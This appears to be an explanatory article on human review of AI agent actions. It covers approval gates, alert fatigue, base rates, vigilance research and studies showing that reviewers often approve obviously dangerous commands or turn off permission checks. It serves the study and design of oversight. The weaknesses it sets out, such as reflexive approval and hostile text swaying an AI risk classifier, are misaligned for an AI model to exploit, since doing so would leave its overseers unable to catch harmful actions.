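# Review queues and alert fatigue in human oversight of automated agents

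## What a review queue is and how a request moves through it

In human oversight of automated agents, the software often stops before acting and waits for a person to approve or refuse. An agent here is software that takes actions such as running commands, sending messages or changing files, and today a language model usually chooses each step. An approval request, known in coding tools as a permission prompt, is a message requesting a person's decision to allow or refuse an action before it happens. The reviewer is the person who decides, and the review queue is the set of requests and other flagged items waiting for a decision.

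When a review queue receives many requests and nearly all are harmless, people stop reading them and approve out of habit. This is usually called approval fatigue. It is a form of alert fatigue, in which people respond less as they receive more alerts, mostly unhelpful ones. The AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability when the US government consulted on agent security, according to a report on managing the risks of agents that accompanies the *Singapore Consensus* on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

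### The path of one request

Suppose a team's agents carry out 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day, ten of which a careful person would refuse. Two reviewers share the work, and each needs two minutes to review one request carefully. One agent, told to free disk space, proposes to delete a folder of old backups.

At this point nothing has happened to the folder. A language model only produces text. It writes a command, and a surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, runs it. The harness can hold a command back after the model has written it, which makes an approval gate possible. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build harnesses, lists approval gates among their recurring parts.

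The next step is to decide whether the request needs human approval. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a page of design guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends using fixed rules for this. The rules take into account the kind of action, what it affects, and current conditions such as the time of day or a recent anomaly. Reading data needs no approval, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and deleting data, moving money or writing to outsiders needs stricter approval. AWS advises against letting a language model make the final decision if it has read the same untrusted material as the agent, because hostile text in that material could lead the model to label a dangerous request low-risk.

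Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a second model for this job in one of its modes, and its design partly answers the objection. Anthropic removes the results of the agent's earlier steps from what the second model receives, so text in a file or on a web page cannot influence that model directly. Standing rules, which are decisions made in advance to allow, ask about or forbid a whole class of actions, mostly take effect before the second model sees anything. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents applies its checks in a similar order. Rules that forbid an action come before the general permission setting, and rules that allow one come after it. Only an action that none of these has settled reaches the function through which a developer can ask a person. Reviewers therefore see whatever the earlier checks leave unsettled, and how sensible their queue is depends on those checks.

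Suppose the team has a rule to ask about deletions. When the agent tries to delete something, the harness saves the agent's state and pauses it. In LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, a function called `interrupt` saves the state, passes the details of the request to the application and waits for an answer. When the answer arrives, the agent restarts the whole step that contains the pause, so anything it did earlier in that step happens twice unless the developer has guarded against it. LangChain also advises developers to recheck outside facts such as prices and stock after a long wait. The state of the backups can change during a wait too. A folder that was safe to delete at ten o'clock may hold the only good copy by noon, and the reviewer's approval would then be based on an outdated description.

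The request meanwhile goes to the reviewer through a message queue, an email or an approval application, and waits. LangGraph sets no limit on the wait. AWS treats a missing time limit as a design mistake, since the agent stalls whenever reviewers are away. It suggests passing overdue requests to a second reviewer or a manager, or falling back on a safe default, which normally means blocking the action. If overdue requests were approved automatically, a backlog would let actions go ahead without review.

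When the reviewer opens the request, AWS wants them to see the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences beside the proposed action. The reviewer approves, refuses or, in some systems, edits the action. The harness then resumes the agent with that answer and records who decided, what they decided, when the notice went out and when the reply came. The time between notice and reply includes the wait in the queue, so it overstates how long anyone spent reading. A refusal doesn't have to end the task, because the agent can look for another way to free the disk space.

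### Approval before, monitoring during, review after

Zhou and colleagues' survey of harnesses describes approval before execution, review after execution, and selective escalation, in which the agent runs freely until a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, makes it stop and ask a person. The escalation rate is the share of an agent's actions that go to a person. It is 100 per cent when the agent asks about every action, and selective escalation is meant to lower it.

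A person can also watch the agent while it works and step in when something looks wrong. Some products require this in certain situations. Bengio and colleagues describe a "watch mode" in Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, that requires a person's active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. People seem to do little live watching when it isn't required. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits for their agents beforehand and planned tasks with them, and the form of oversight they discussed most was reviewing finished work. They rarely watched agents live, which the researchers suspect is because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the study is better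 evidence of what forms oversight can take than of how common each one is.

Code review is the most common kind of review after an agent has acted. It works because the agent edits a working copy, and a person reads the changes before they join the shared product. How closely people read depends on the stakes. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they read and approved every line of serious software, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Deleting a backup or sending an email takes effect immediately, so a later review can discover the harm but not prevent it.

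A queue remains even when review moves to the end. Developers in the same interviews complained about the volume of code and about having to reread all of it each time the agent revised its work, because a small fix might have introduced unrelated changes.

### False alarms, misses and the base rate

The team with 2,000 actions a day doesn't have time to review them all carefully. At two minutes each, the reviews would take 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours, and the two reviewers have 16 hours a day between them. They could look carefully at 480 actions, less than a quarter of the total, or they could give every action about 29 seconds and take no breaks.

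So the team has to send some actions for review and let the rest run, and it will make two kinds of mistakes. A false alarm is an action sent to a reviewer that did not need review. A miss is a harmful action that runs, either because it was never sent for review or because the reviewer approved it. Suppose the team's rules send 200 actions a day to the reviewers, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones.

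| | Harmful actions (10) | Harmless actions (1,990) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a reviewer (200) | 8: catches if the reviewer refuses, misses if the reviewer approves | 192: false alarms |
| Run without review (1,800) | 2: misses | 1,798: no review needed, none given |

The two harmful actions in the bottom row never appear in the queue, so even conscientious reviewers cannot catch them. The reviewers' record of decisions contains no sign of these actions.

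The base rate is the share of all actions that should be refused, here 10 in 2,000, or 0.5 per cent. When it is this low, even good rules fill the queue with false alarms. The rules in this example flag 80 per cent of the harmful actions and fewer than 10 per cent of the harmless ones, yet 24 of every 25 requests in the queue are harmless. A reviewer who approved all 200 requests without opening them would be right 96 per cent of the time. The share of correct decisions is therefore a nearly useless measure of whether the review works. The useful measure is how many of the eight harmful requests the reviewers refuse.

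The example's base rate of one in 200 may be higher than is realistic. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions by coding agents inside OpenAI. Under manual approval, 720 of them would have interrupted a user. An automated reviewer checked those 720 and refused 7, which is 0.07 per cent of all actions and about a seventh of the rate in the example. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and warns that the ratios vary with the setting. The automated reviewer may also have refused actions that a person should have approved, or let harmful ones through. Even so, the figures suggest that the example does not make the reviewers' task look harder than it is.

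### How current products ask

Coding tools differ in which actions need a person's approval. In Claude Code's Manual mode, this depends on the kind of action, and the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In OpenAI's Codex, it depends on where the agent is acting. The agent can freely edit files and run commands inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it asks before editing files outside that area or using the network.

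Both companies now also let software review requests in place of the user. Codex sends requests to the user by default, but a setting sends eligible ones to a reviewer agent instead. Anthropic has made auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, the default for interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code. If that model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

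Agent frameworks leave more to the developer. In LangGraph, the developer can put an `interrupt` anywhere in an agent's code, including inside a tool, so that the tool pauses whenever the agent calls it. The developer also decides what the reviewer sees and whether the reviewer replies with a yes or no or with an edited version of the action.

Amazon Bedrock Agents, AWS's service for building agents, offers two kinds of confirmation. The AWS tutorial *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* shows both, using an employee's request for leave as the example. With user confirmation, the employee sees the action and its details and presses Confirm or Reject. With return of control, the employee gets a form and can correct the details, such as the start date if the three days of leave begin on a Sunday. The application, rather than the agent, then submits the request.

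The form takes more work to build, and it lets the employee change the request after the agent has checked their balance. An employee with five days left could change a three-day request to a hundred days, and only the application's own checks would stop it. AWS offers no measurements of whether people read more carefully when given a form instead of a button.

### The task that automation leaves to people

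The difficulty is much older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses chemical plants and flight decks, where designers were replacing human operators with automatic control. A designer who distrusts the operator automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the rest. Much of that work is monitoring, which means watching a system that nearly always works in order to notice when it fails.

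Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance from around 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Requiring people to act does not guarantee that they pay attention. Plants made operators write down instrument readings at intervals, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Pressing Approve takes even less effort, so a reviewer could do it without taking in the request.

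The half-hour limit concerns watching a source on which little happens, so it applies better to live monitoring of an agent than to a review queue. In the example above, two people share 200 requests, so each receives one about every five minutes. Bainbridge's remedy for quiet monitoring was an automatic alarm, and an approval request is a kind of alarm. But Bainbridge also warned that many flashing red lights confuse the operator, and asked who would notice when the alarm system had stopped working.

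If a company automates a decision because a computer makes it faster and weighs more factors, a person cannot check in real time that the computer is deciding correctly, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. That is too strong for agents, since a reviewer often knows things the agent does not, such as whether anyone still needs those backups. Her argument applies most strongly when the reviewer has only the agent's own account of what it is about to do. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge's paper, objects to treating variability in human performance as a liability to remove or control, and argues that few of the usual remedies would work without it. Neither paper measured how reviewers handle a stream of approval requests.

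## Why people stop reading repeated alerts

Experiments on radar watching, alarms, baggage screening and security warnings point to several reasons why people respond less to repeated alerts. Some concern how long a person has been at the task, and others concern what the person has learned about the alerts or how much they trust the machine. A break will help a tired reviewer, but not one who responds less because they have correctly noticed that 24 requests in 25 are harmless.

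### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more submarines the longer they watched, although they were well trained and motivated. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, recounts how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In the test he published in 1948, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a pointer moved round a blank white surface one step every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, and the person watching had to report each skip. Accuracy dropped by about 10 per cent after half an hour and then fell more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and it is the basis for the half-hour limit that Bainbridge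 applied to control rooms.

A half-hour break after the first half hour fully restored performance. In another version, people waited for a telephone call while they watched. After an hour, the caller told them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. Telling people in advance when to be on high alert made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of 75 years of this research, count the call as an interruption and report that urging people to be attentive had no effect. But the call both interrupted people and urged them to try harder, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

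Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, a way of analysing yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty, offers two candidates. One is sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from other events. The other is the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. Researchers calculate sensitivity, written d′, from the share of targets a person reports (H) and the share of other events the person wrongly reports (F):

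d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose a reviewer begins the day by refusing 80 per cent of harmful requests and 10 per cent of harmless ones. That gives a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12. By the afternoon the reviewer refuses only 50 per cent of the harmful requests and 1.7 per cent of the harmless ones, and d′ is still 2.12. The reviewer can tell the two kinds apart as well as before but has become more reluctant to refuse. If the reviewer had still refused 10 per cent of the harmless requests, d′ would have fallen to 1.28, which would mean the reviewer had become worse at telling the two kinds apart.

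In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people's criterion became stricter during a watch, while J. Mackworth and Taylor, using a different task, found that sensitivity fell. Parasuraman later found a loss of sensitivity only when events came quickly, at 30 a minute, and people had to compare each one with a standard they remembered. In 1995 See and colleagues analysed 42 studies and found losses of sensitivity across a much wider range of tasks. Thomson and colleagues objected that people in modern experiments make so few mistaken reports to begin with that the number can't fall much further, so a stricter criterion looks like lost sensitivity in the calculation. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen but think it goes too far to dismiss every loss of sensitivity. They also stress that the person may have stopped looking for a while. When researchers reanalysed one large set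 of data to allow for such lapses, they found evidence of lapses instead of lost sensitivity.

A reviewer in the example team receives a request about every five minutes, a far slower pace than in the experiments where sensitivity reliably fell. A stricter criterion or a lapse therefore seems more likely than a drop in sensitivity. Either would produce more approvals, but a reviewer with a stricter criterion has still read the request.

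*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) covers theories of why attention drifts, ranging from exhausted mental resources to boredom. In one of these, the opportunity-cost model, people weigh the benefit of staying on a task against whatever else they could be doing, mostly without noticing that they are doing so. This model seems to fit reviewers who have other work to do.

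Some people do this kind of work for long stretches without getting worse. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* covers 360 specialists who examined the screening mammograms of 1,069,566 women. Their rate of finding cancer did not change over the course of 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Examining a mammogram is more like reviewing an approval request than watching a moving pointer is, because the image stays on the screen and the specialist must decide on every case. But specialists also know that a missed cancer can kill someone. Reviewers of agent actions have less training for their task and usually less at stake, so they may still get worse over a long queue.

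### Alarms that are usually wrong

People also learn how far to trust an alarm. If it is usually false, they respond to it less, which human-factors researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted students working on a task with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students showed probability matching, meaning that they matched their response rate to the share of true alarms and responded to about half when about half were true. The other 10 per cent responded to all of the alarms or none. More urgent alarms changed the response rate only modestly.

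Matching is a poor strategy when the alarms look alike. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, c the time it takes to check it and L the loss if a harmful action goes through, measured in reviewer time. Checking is worthwhile when p × L is greater than c. If one request is worth checking, every other request that looks the same is too, so a reviewer should check all of them or none. In the example, 8 of the 200 requests are harmful, so p is 0.04. If a two-minute check always finds the problem, checking everything is worthwhile when L is more than 50 minutes, and the loss from deleting the only good backup would be far greater than that.

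A reviewer who matched their rate of checking to the rate of harmful requests would check about 4 per cent of the queue, or 8 requests a day. If they picked those 8 at random, they would find about one harmful action every three days on average. This calculation assumes the pattern holds well below 25 per cent, the lowest reliability the students faced. Real requests also don't all look alike, and a command that deletes a folder stands out from one that lists its contents. Even so, the calculation shows how a reviewer can act on an accurate sense of the odds and still catch almost nothing.

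Probability matching may also explain part of the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies in which people seemed to start a monitoring session expecting more targets than there were. As they learned the true rate, they reported fewer. On this view, the main reason reviewers flag fewer problems by the afternoon is that they have learned how rarely anything is wrong, though tiredness may contribute.

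*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that the low base rate behind the team's false alarms is typical of many real settings. A more sensitive alarm would only add to the false alarms. In laboratory experiments, people who can check whether an alarm is real show a much weaker cry-wolf effect, though the workload of their other tasks still affects how they respond. An approval request that shows what is in the folder allows that kind of check, but one that shows only a command may not.

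### Targets that rarely appear

In the studies of alarms, people decide whether to respond at all. Experiments on searching for rare objects show that people who do look can still miss things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for objects in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. People missed about 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

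Some of these misses happen because people get used to answering "no" quickly after a long run of empty images, and give that answer just as they notice the target. In later experiments, people who had a chance to correct their last answer caught many of these mistakes. Reviewers rarely get that chance with approval requests, because the agent acts as soon as they click.

A much larger set of data comes from a game in which players search bags for illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* that 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players spotted these 27 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. Players had also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so expectation alone does not explain the gap.

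Judging by the figures, the rate for each kind of target seems to matter as well as the overall rate. The example team's rules help by raising the harmful share from 0.5 per cent of all actions to 4 per cent of the queue. But the eight harmful requests might each be a different kind of mistake, such as a deleted backup or a leaked password. Each kind would then make up only 0.5 per cent of the queue, and a reviewer who had never seen a leaked password in a command might miss it.

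People can still find most targets when targets are rare. Screening in the mammogram study found cancer in 8,761 women, fewer than one in a hundred of those screened. Another 2,046 women developed symptoms of cancer within three years, so screening found about 81 per cent of the known cases, and some of the rest may not have been visible at the time. Two readers independently checked each woman's mammograms, which a team with two busy reviewers can seldom do for every request.

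### The same message again

Habituation occurs when people pay less attention to a signal after repeated exposure. Unlike the cry-wolf effect, it can happen even when the signal is always accurate.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, showed people computer security warnings while scanning their brains. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further viewings. It fell much less for polymorphic warnings, which changed their appearance each time.

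Much of the same team then followed people for longer. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues combined brain scans with eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined over the week but partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower among those whose warnings changed in appearance. The field experiment matters most here because it measured whether people acted on the warnings, whereas the brain scans measured only attention.

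App permission requests closely resemble an agent's approval requests. In both cases, software needs permission to do something, the person wants it to proceed, and the message looks nearly the same every time. But each reviewer in the example receives a hundred requests a day, far more than the number of apps most people install in a day.

### Trust in a machine that is usually right

In research on automation, complacency means checking a machine less than its reliability warrants. In an influential experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines and corrected faults. The system sometimes failed, and the participants had to notice. They noticed far fewer failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. When they only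 had to watch the engines, they noticed most failures whether the system's reliability was constant or varied.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this and later work in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They attributed it largely to where people direct their attention, since a person with several tasks looks least at the one that seems to be working without help.

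An approval queue combines complacency with the cry-wolf effect. Each harmless request gives the reviewer reason to think that the rules flag things needlessly and that the agent can be trusted. Both beliefs encourage approval, and at 192 requests a day they are reinforced often. In a cockpit, the alarm and the automation are often separate systems, and a false alarm from one doesn't make the other look better.

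### Overload and desensitisation in 112 clinicians

Alert fatigue has been a problem in hospitals and clinics for decades, because electronic health records warn doctors about drug interactions and remind them about tests and vaccinations. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) uses such records to compare two explanations. The first is cognitive overload, where people receive too much information to pick out what matters, especially when much of it is uninformative. The second is desensitisation, which is close to habituation: people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

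Ancker and colleagues studied three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The clinicians had received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care and 326,203 drug alerts. More than a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders repeated one the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. The researchers used these repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they couldn't review more than a million alerts by hand.

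Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. If the effect compounds, two additional reminders would cut acceptance by about half. Acceptance was also 10 per cent lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. For the middle half of clinicians, that share ranged from about 16 to 35 per cent, and the estimate implies that acceptance drops by about a third across that range. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference.

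These results favour overload, but they come from comparing clinicians' average acceptance rates, not from giving the same clinician more reminders. Clinicians with sicker patients receive more reminders and may have better reasons to set some aside. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for how many illnesses patients had, but such adjustments are never complete. Overload alone also doesn't explain why clinicians were nearly twice as likely to accept reminders for each additional *drug alert* they received per visit. The researchers suspected some unmeasured difference between patients, and such a difference could have affected the main result too.

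The workload finding is also easy to overgeneralize. Ancker and colleagues counted a year's patients and visits, which is a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was when an alert appeared. They had no data on time pressure or interruptions, so the finding may not apply to a reviewer with 30 requests waiting.

The researchers tested for desensitisation by checking whether acceptance of newly introduced reminders declined after an early peak. Only six reminders had enough data, from 46 clinicians. Acceptance of one declined as expected, but it was a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly and then fell, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern. Ancker and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support desensitisation. However, the test was weak because the typical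 clinician already received more than 4,000 reminders a year, and a new one differed only in its wording. If clinicians had become used to the format, they would have done so before the study began. Monthly averages would also hide a fall that happened within the first few viewings, as it did in the brain scans.

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 physicians who received alerts about patients who might be suitable for a clinical trial. Their response rate fell by 2.7 per cent with each time period but was still between 30 and 40 per cent after 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues give the period as one week. The trade publication Health Data Management, in *Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, gives it as two weeks, with a starting rate of about 50 per cent. The arithmetic supports two weeks, because over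 36 weeks a fall every two weeks would take the rate from 50 per cent to about 31, whereas a weekly fall would take it to about 19.

Referrals to the trial, which the alerts were meant to prompt, fell much further, from about 33 per cent to 9 per cent. Many physicians therefore kept answering the alerts but referred fewer patients. A team that measured only whether reviewers responded to requests would miss this kind of decline.

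These alerts were probably too few to cause overload. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports a total of 907, or about five per physician in 36 weeks. Desensitisation is a better explanation, but physicians may also have concluded that the trial suited few of their patients, or have already referred those it did suit. Together, the two studies give good reason to believe that people respond less often when alerts are numerous and repeated, but they don't show how much of the decline comes from exposure alone.

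### What an override rate can and cannot show

An override means dismissing an alert or acting against it. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Later figures are often near the top of that range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 alerts. Such figures could equally result from careful doctors dismissing unhelpful alerts, though people often cite them as proof of alert fatigue.

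A reviewer who approves a flagged action overrides the rule that flagged it. In the example team, two perfect reviewers would approve the 192 harmless requests and refuse the 8 harmful ones, for an override rate of 96 per cent. Two reviewers who approved everything unread would have a rate of 100 per cent. The difference is only four percentage points, and an ordinary day-to-day change in the agents' work could move the rate by as much.

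Experts who reviewed individual overrides judged many of them correct. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, researchers sampled 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68 per cent of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and dangerously low blood pressure. A study of 157,000 alerts, which Fierce Healthcare describes in *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*, found that clinicians overrode 52 per cent of them and that 53 per cent of those overrides were appropriate. This implies that clinicians wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all the alerts.

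Clinicians often know something that the alert does not take into account. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (Isaac, Weissman and Davis, 2009) found that the odds of accepting a drug-interaction alert were about 97 per cent lower when the patient had already taken the drug. If a patient has taken a combination without harm, that is some evidence that it is safe for them. Acceptance also varies with who receives the alert. In Ancker and colleagues' data, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, although both groups accepted fewer than 1 per cent.

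A correct override doesn't prove that anyone read the alert. A doctor who dismisses every alert without looking will be right whenever the alert is wrong, and experts who check the decision afterwards will mark it as appropriate. A rise in *wrong* overrides as alerts increase would be better evidence of fatigue. Ancker and colleagues cite a study by Miller and colleagues in which the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts was the number of non-critical alerts arriving at the same time.

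Improvements in the override rate can mislead too. Ancker and colleagues also cite Simpao and colleagues, who reported that pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 per cent after a hospital switched off irrelevant alerts. The pharmacists may have started paying more attention, but removing the alerts could have produced the same fall by itself. If pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 of those 93, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86 per cent, without reading any alert more carefully.

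### What the mechanisms mean for design

If the main problem is a long watch, the best-supported remedy is a proper break, and reviewers can take turns so that somebody is always fresh. Feedback also helps. Mackworth found that telling people how they were doing could reduce or remove the decrement, and *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) reports a benefit from periodic feedback that depends on the person's cognitive ability. Feedback is harder to arrange for a review queue, because a team often finds out late, or never, that an approval was wrong. A notice reminding reviewers to stay alert is easy to post, but there is little reason to expect it to help much.

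Countering the cry-wolf effect means reducing false alarms, probably by a lot. Suppose a quarter of the team's 200 requests repeat ones that reviewers have already approved. Removing those 50 would leave 8 harmful requests in 150, raising the harmful share only from 4 to about 5 per cent. To reach the 25 per cent of Bliss and colleagues' least reliable alarm, the team would have to cut the queue to 32 requests without losing any of the harmful ones. Few filtering rules are that accurate, and rules that remove more requests would let more harmful actions run without review. It still makes sense to start with repeats, because Ancker and colleagues found lower acceptance where repeats were common. The team should match repeats on what the action affects as well as on the command, since deleting a folder may be disastrous even if deleting the same folder a few days earlier was harmless.

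Reducing false alarms also makes harmful requests a larger share of those that remain, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. Adding harmless test requests that look dangerous can make harmful requests seem even more common. The experiments with correctable answers suggest a simpler measure, holding an approved action for a few seconds so that the reviewer can withdraw approval. This would help only with hasty clicks, because reviewers wouldn't withdraw approval of a request they had never read.

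A designer can try to counter habituation by changing how requests look, and it makes sense to tie the change to what the agent is about to do. A deletion that looks different from a file edit attracts attention and helps the reviewer recognise the action. Random colour changes may attract attention for a while, but they give the reviewer no reason to revise the well-founded belief that the next request is probably harmless.

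Complacency is harder to prevent through design because it grows as agents improve. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusions support giving reviewers fewer competing tasks while they review, rather than relying on experienced reviewers or more practice. A developer who approves a dependable agent's actions while writing other code is in much the same position as the people in the flight simulator whose automatic system had constant reliability. Those people missed most of the system's failures when they had other tasks to do.

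## What has been measured when people review AI agents

Most direct measurements of people reviewing AI agents date from 2026. The largest experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post announcing that a second model would take over most approvals from users of the company's coding agent.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

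Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused, while the company's automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The margin of error for the human figure is about two percentage points either way. About 17 per cent of testers refused the command early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more prompts.

If the reviewers in the example team refused 13.6 per cent of harmful requests, they would stop about one of the eight that reach them each day. Two more never enter the queue, so about nine of the ten harmful actions would run. Each reviewer would reach the fiftieth request around the middle of the day. If they refused 17 per cent of harmful requests before that point and 5 per cent after it, they would refuse slightly less than one a day between them. Their requests arrive about five minutes apart, though, so they might recover a little between requests.

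The fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who had already gone through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic doesn't give the size of each group, but if no group refused at a rate above 17 per cent, the overall rate means that at most 28 per cent of testers were in the group that had gone through 50 prompts. That would be about 300 people and 15 refusals. Unless the group was much smaller than this, a gap of 12 points is too large to be due to chance.

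Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify changing how it works. An outside vendor recorded the approvals, which helps, but the post does not reproduce the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how obvious they were. The company also compared its automated reviewer with people clicking through prompts, not with people reviewing carefully. In an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic warned that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

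The test environment is a bigger obstacle to applying the 13.6 per cent to real work. The testers were using disposable machines and had nothing of their own to lose, so they could understand that a command would wipe the machine and still see no reason to refuse it. Developers on their own machines would probably refuse more often. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, and these testers still approved the command six times out of seven. The experiment is good evidence that people working through a stream of prompts can approve an obviously dangerous command, but weaker evidence of how often they do so at work.

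### Approval rates in everyday use

Anthropic also reported that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and took this as a sign that many approve by reflex. The company accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which weakens the inference considerably. As with clinicians' overrides, careful reviewers could have the same approval rate. Two perfect reviewers in the example team would approve 96 per cent of their queue, and OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99 per cent of the actions it checked.

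The engineering post gave an earlier figure of 93 per cent. The rise could mean that people read less or that the agent proposed fewer bad commands. To tell these apart, Anthropic would need to know how many of the prompts people should have refused.

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. They therefore reject one kind of request far more often than another, which makes it hard to argue that they approve whatever appears. But the reasons for rejection differ, since a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for a better one. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, chosen by 65 per cent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only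 34 per cent chose a risky or destructive command. Developers seem to encounter bad plans much more often than dangerous commands, so they would reject more plans even if they read both equally well.

Many users have also stopped some of the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Most of these rules were very broad, and for 43 per cent of users they let the agent run anything through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice is close to allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off. The 97 per cent covers only the prompts that people still see, so it excludes these automatic approvals and the users who found the prompts so unhelpful that they turned them off.

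### Why people refused more in a study of everyday tasks

People can do much better than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

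Yan's participants also approved 94 per cent of the actions that the task required, so they distinguished harmful actions from required ones fairly well, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. Anthropic did not report how often its testers refused harmless prompts, but if they did so 3 per cent of the time, as ordinary users do, their d′ would be about 0.8. Someone with the sensitivity of Yan's participants who refused only 3 per cent of harmless requests would still refuse about 47 per cent of harmful ones, so greater reluctance to refuse can't account for the whole gap. The testers seem to have been worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as they would be if many of them weren't reading the prompts.

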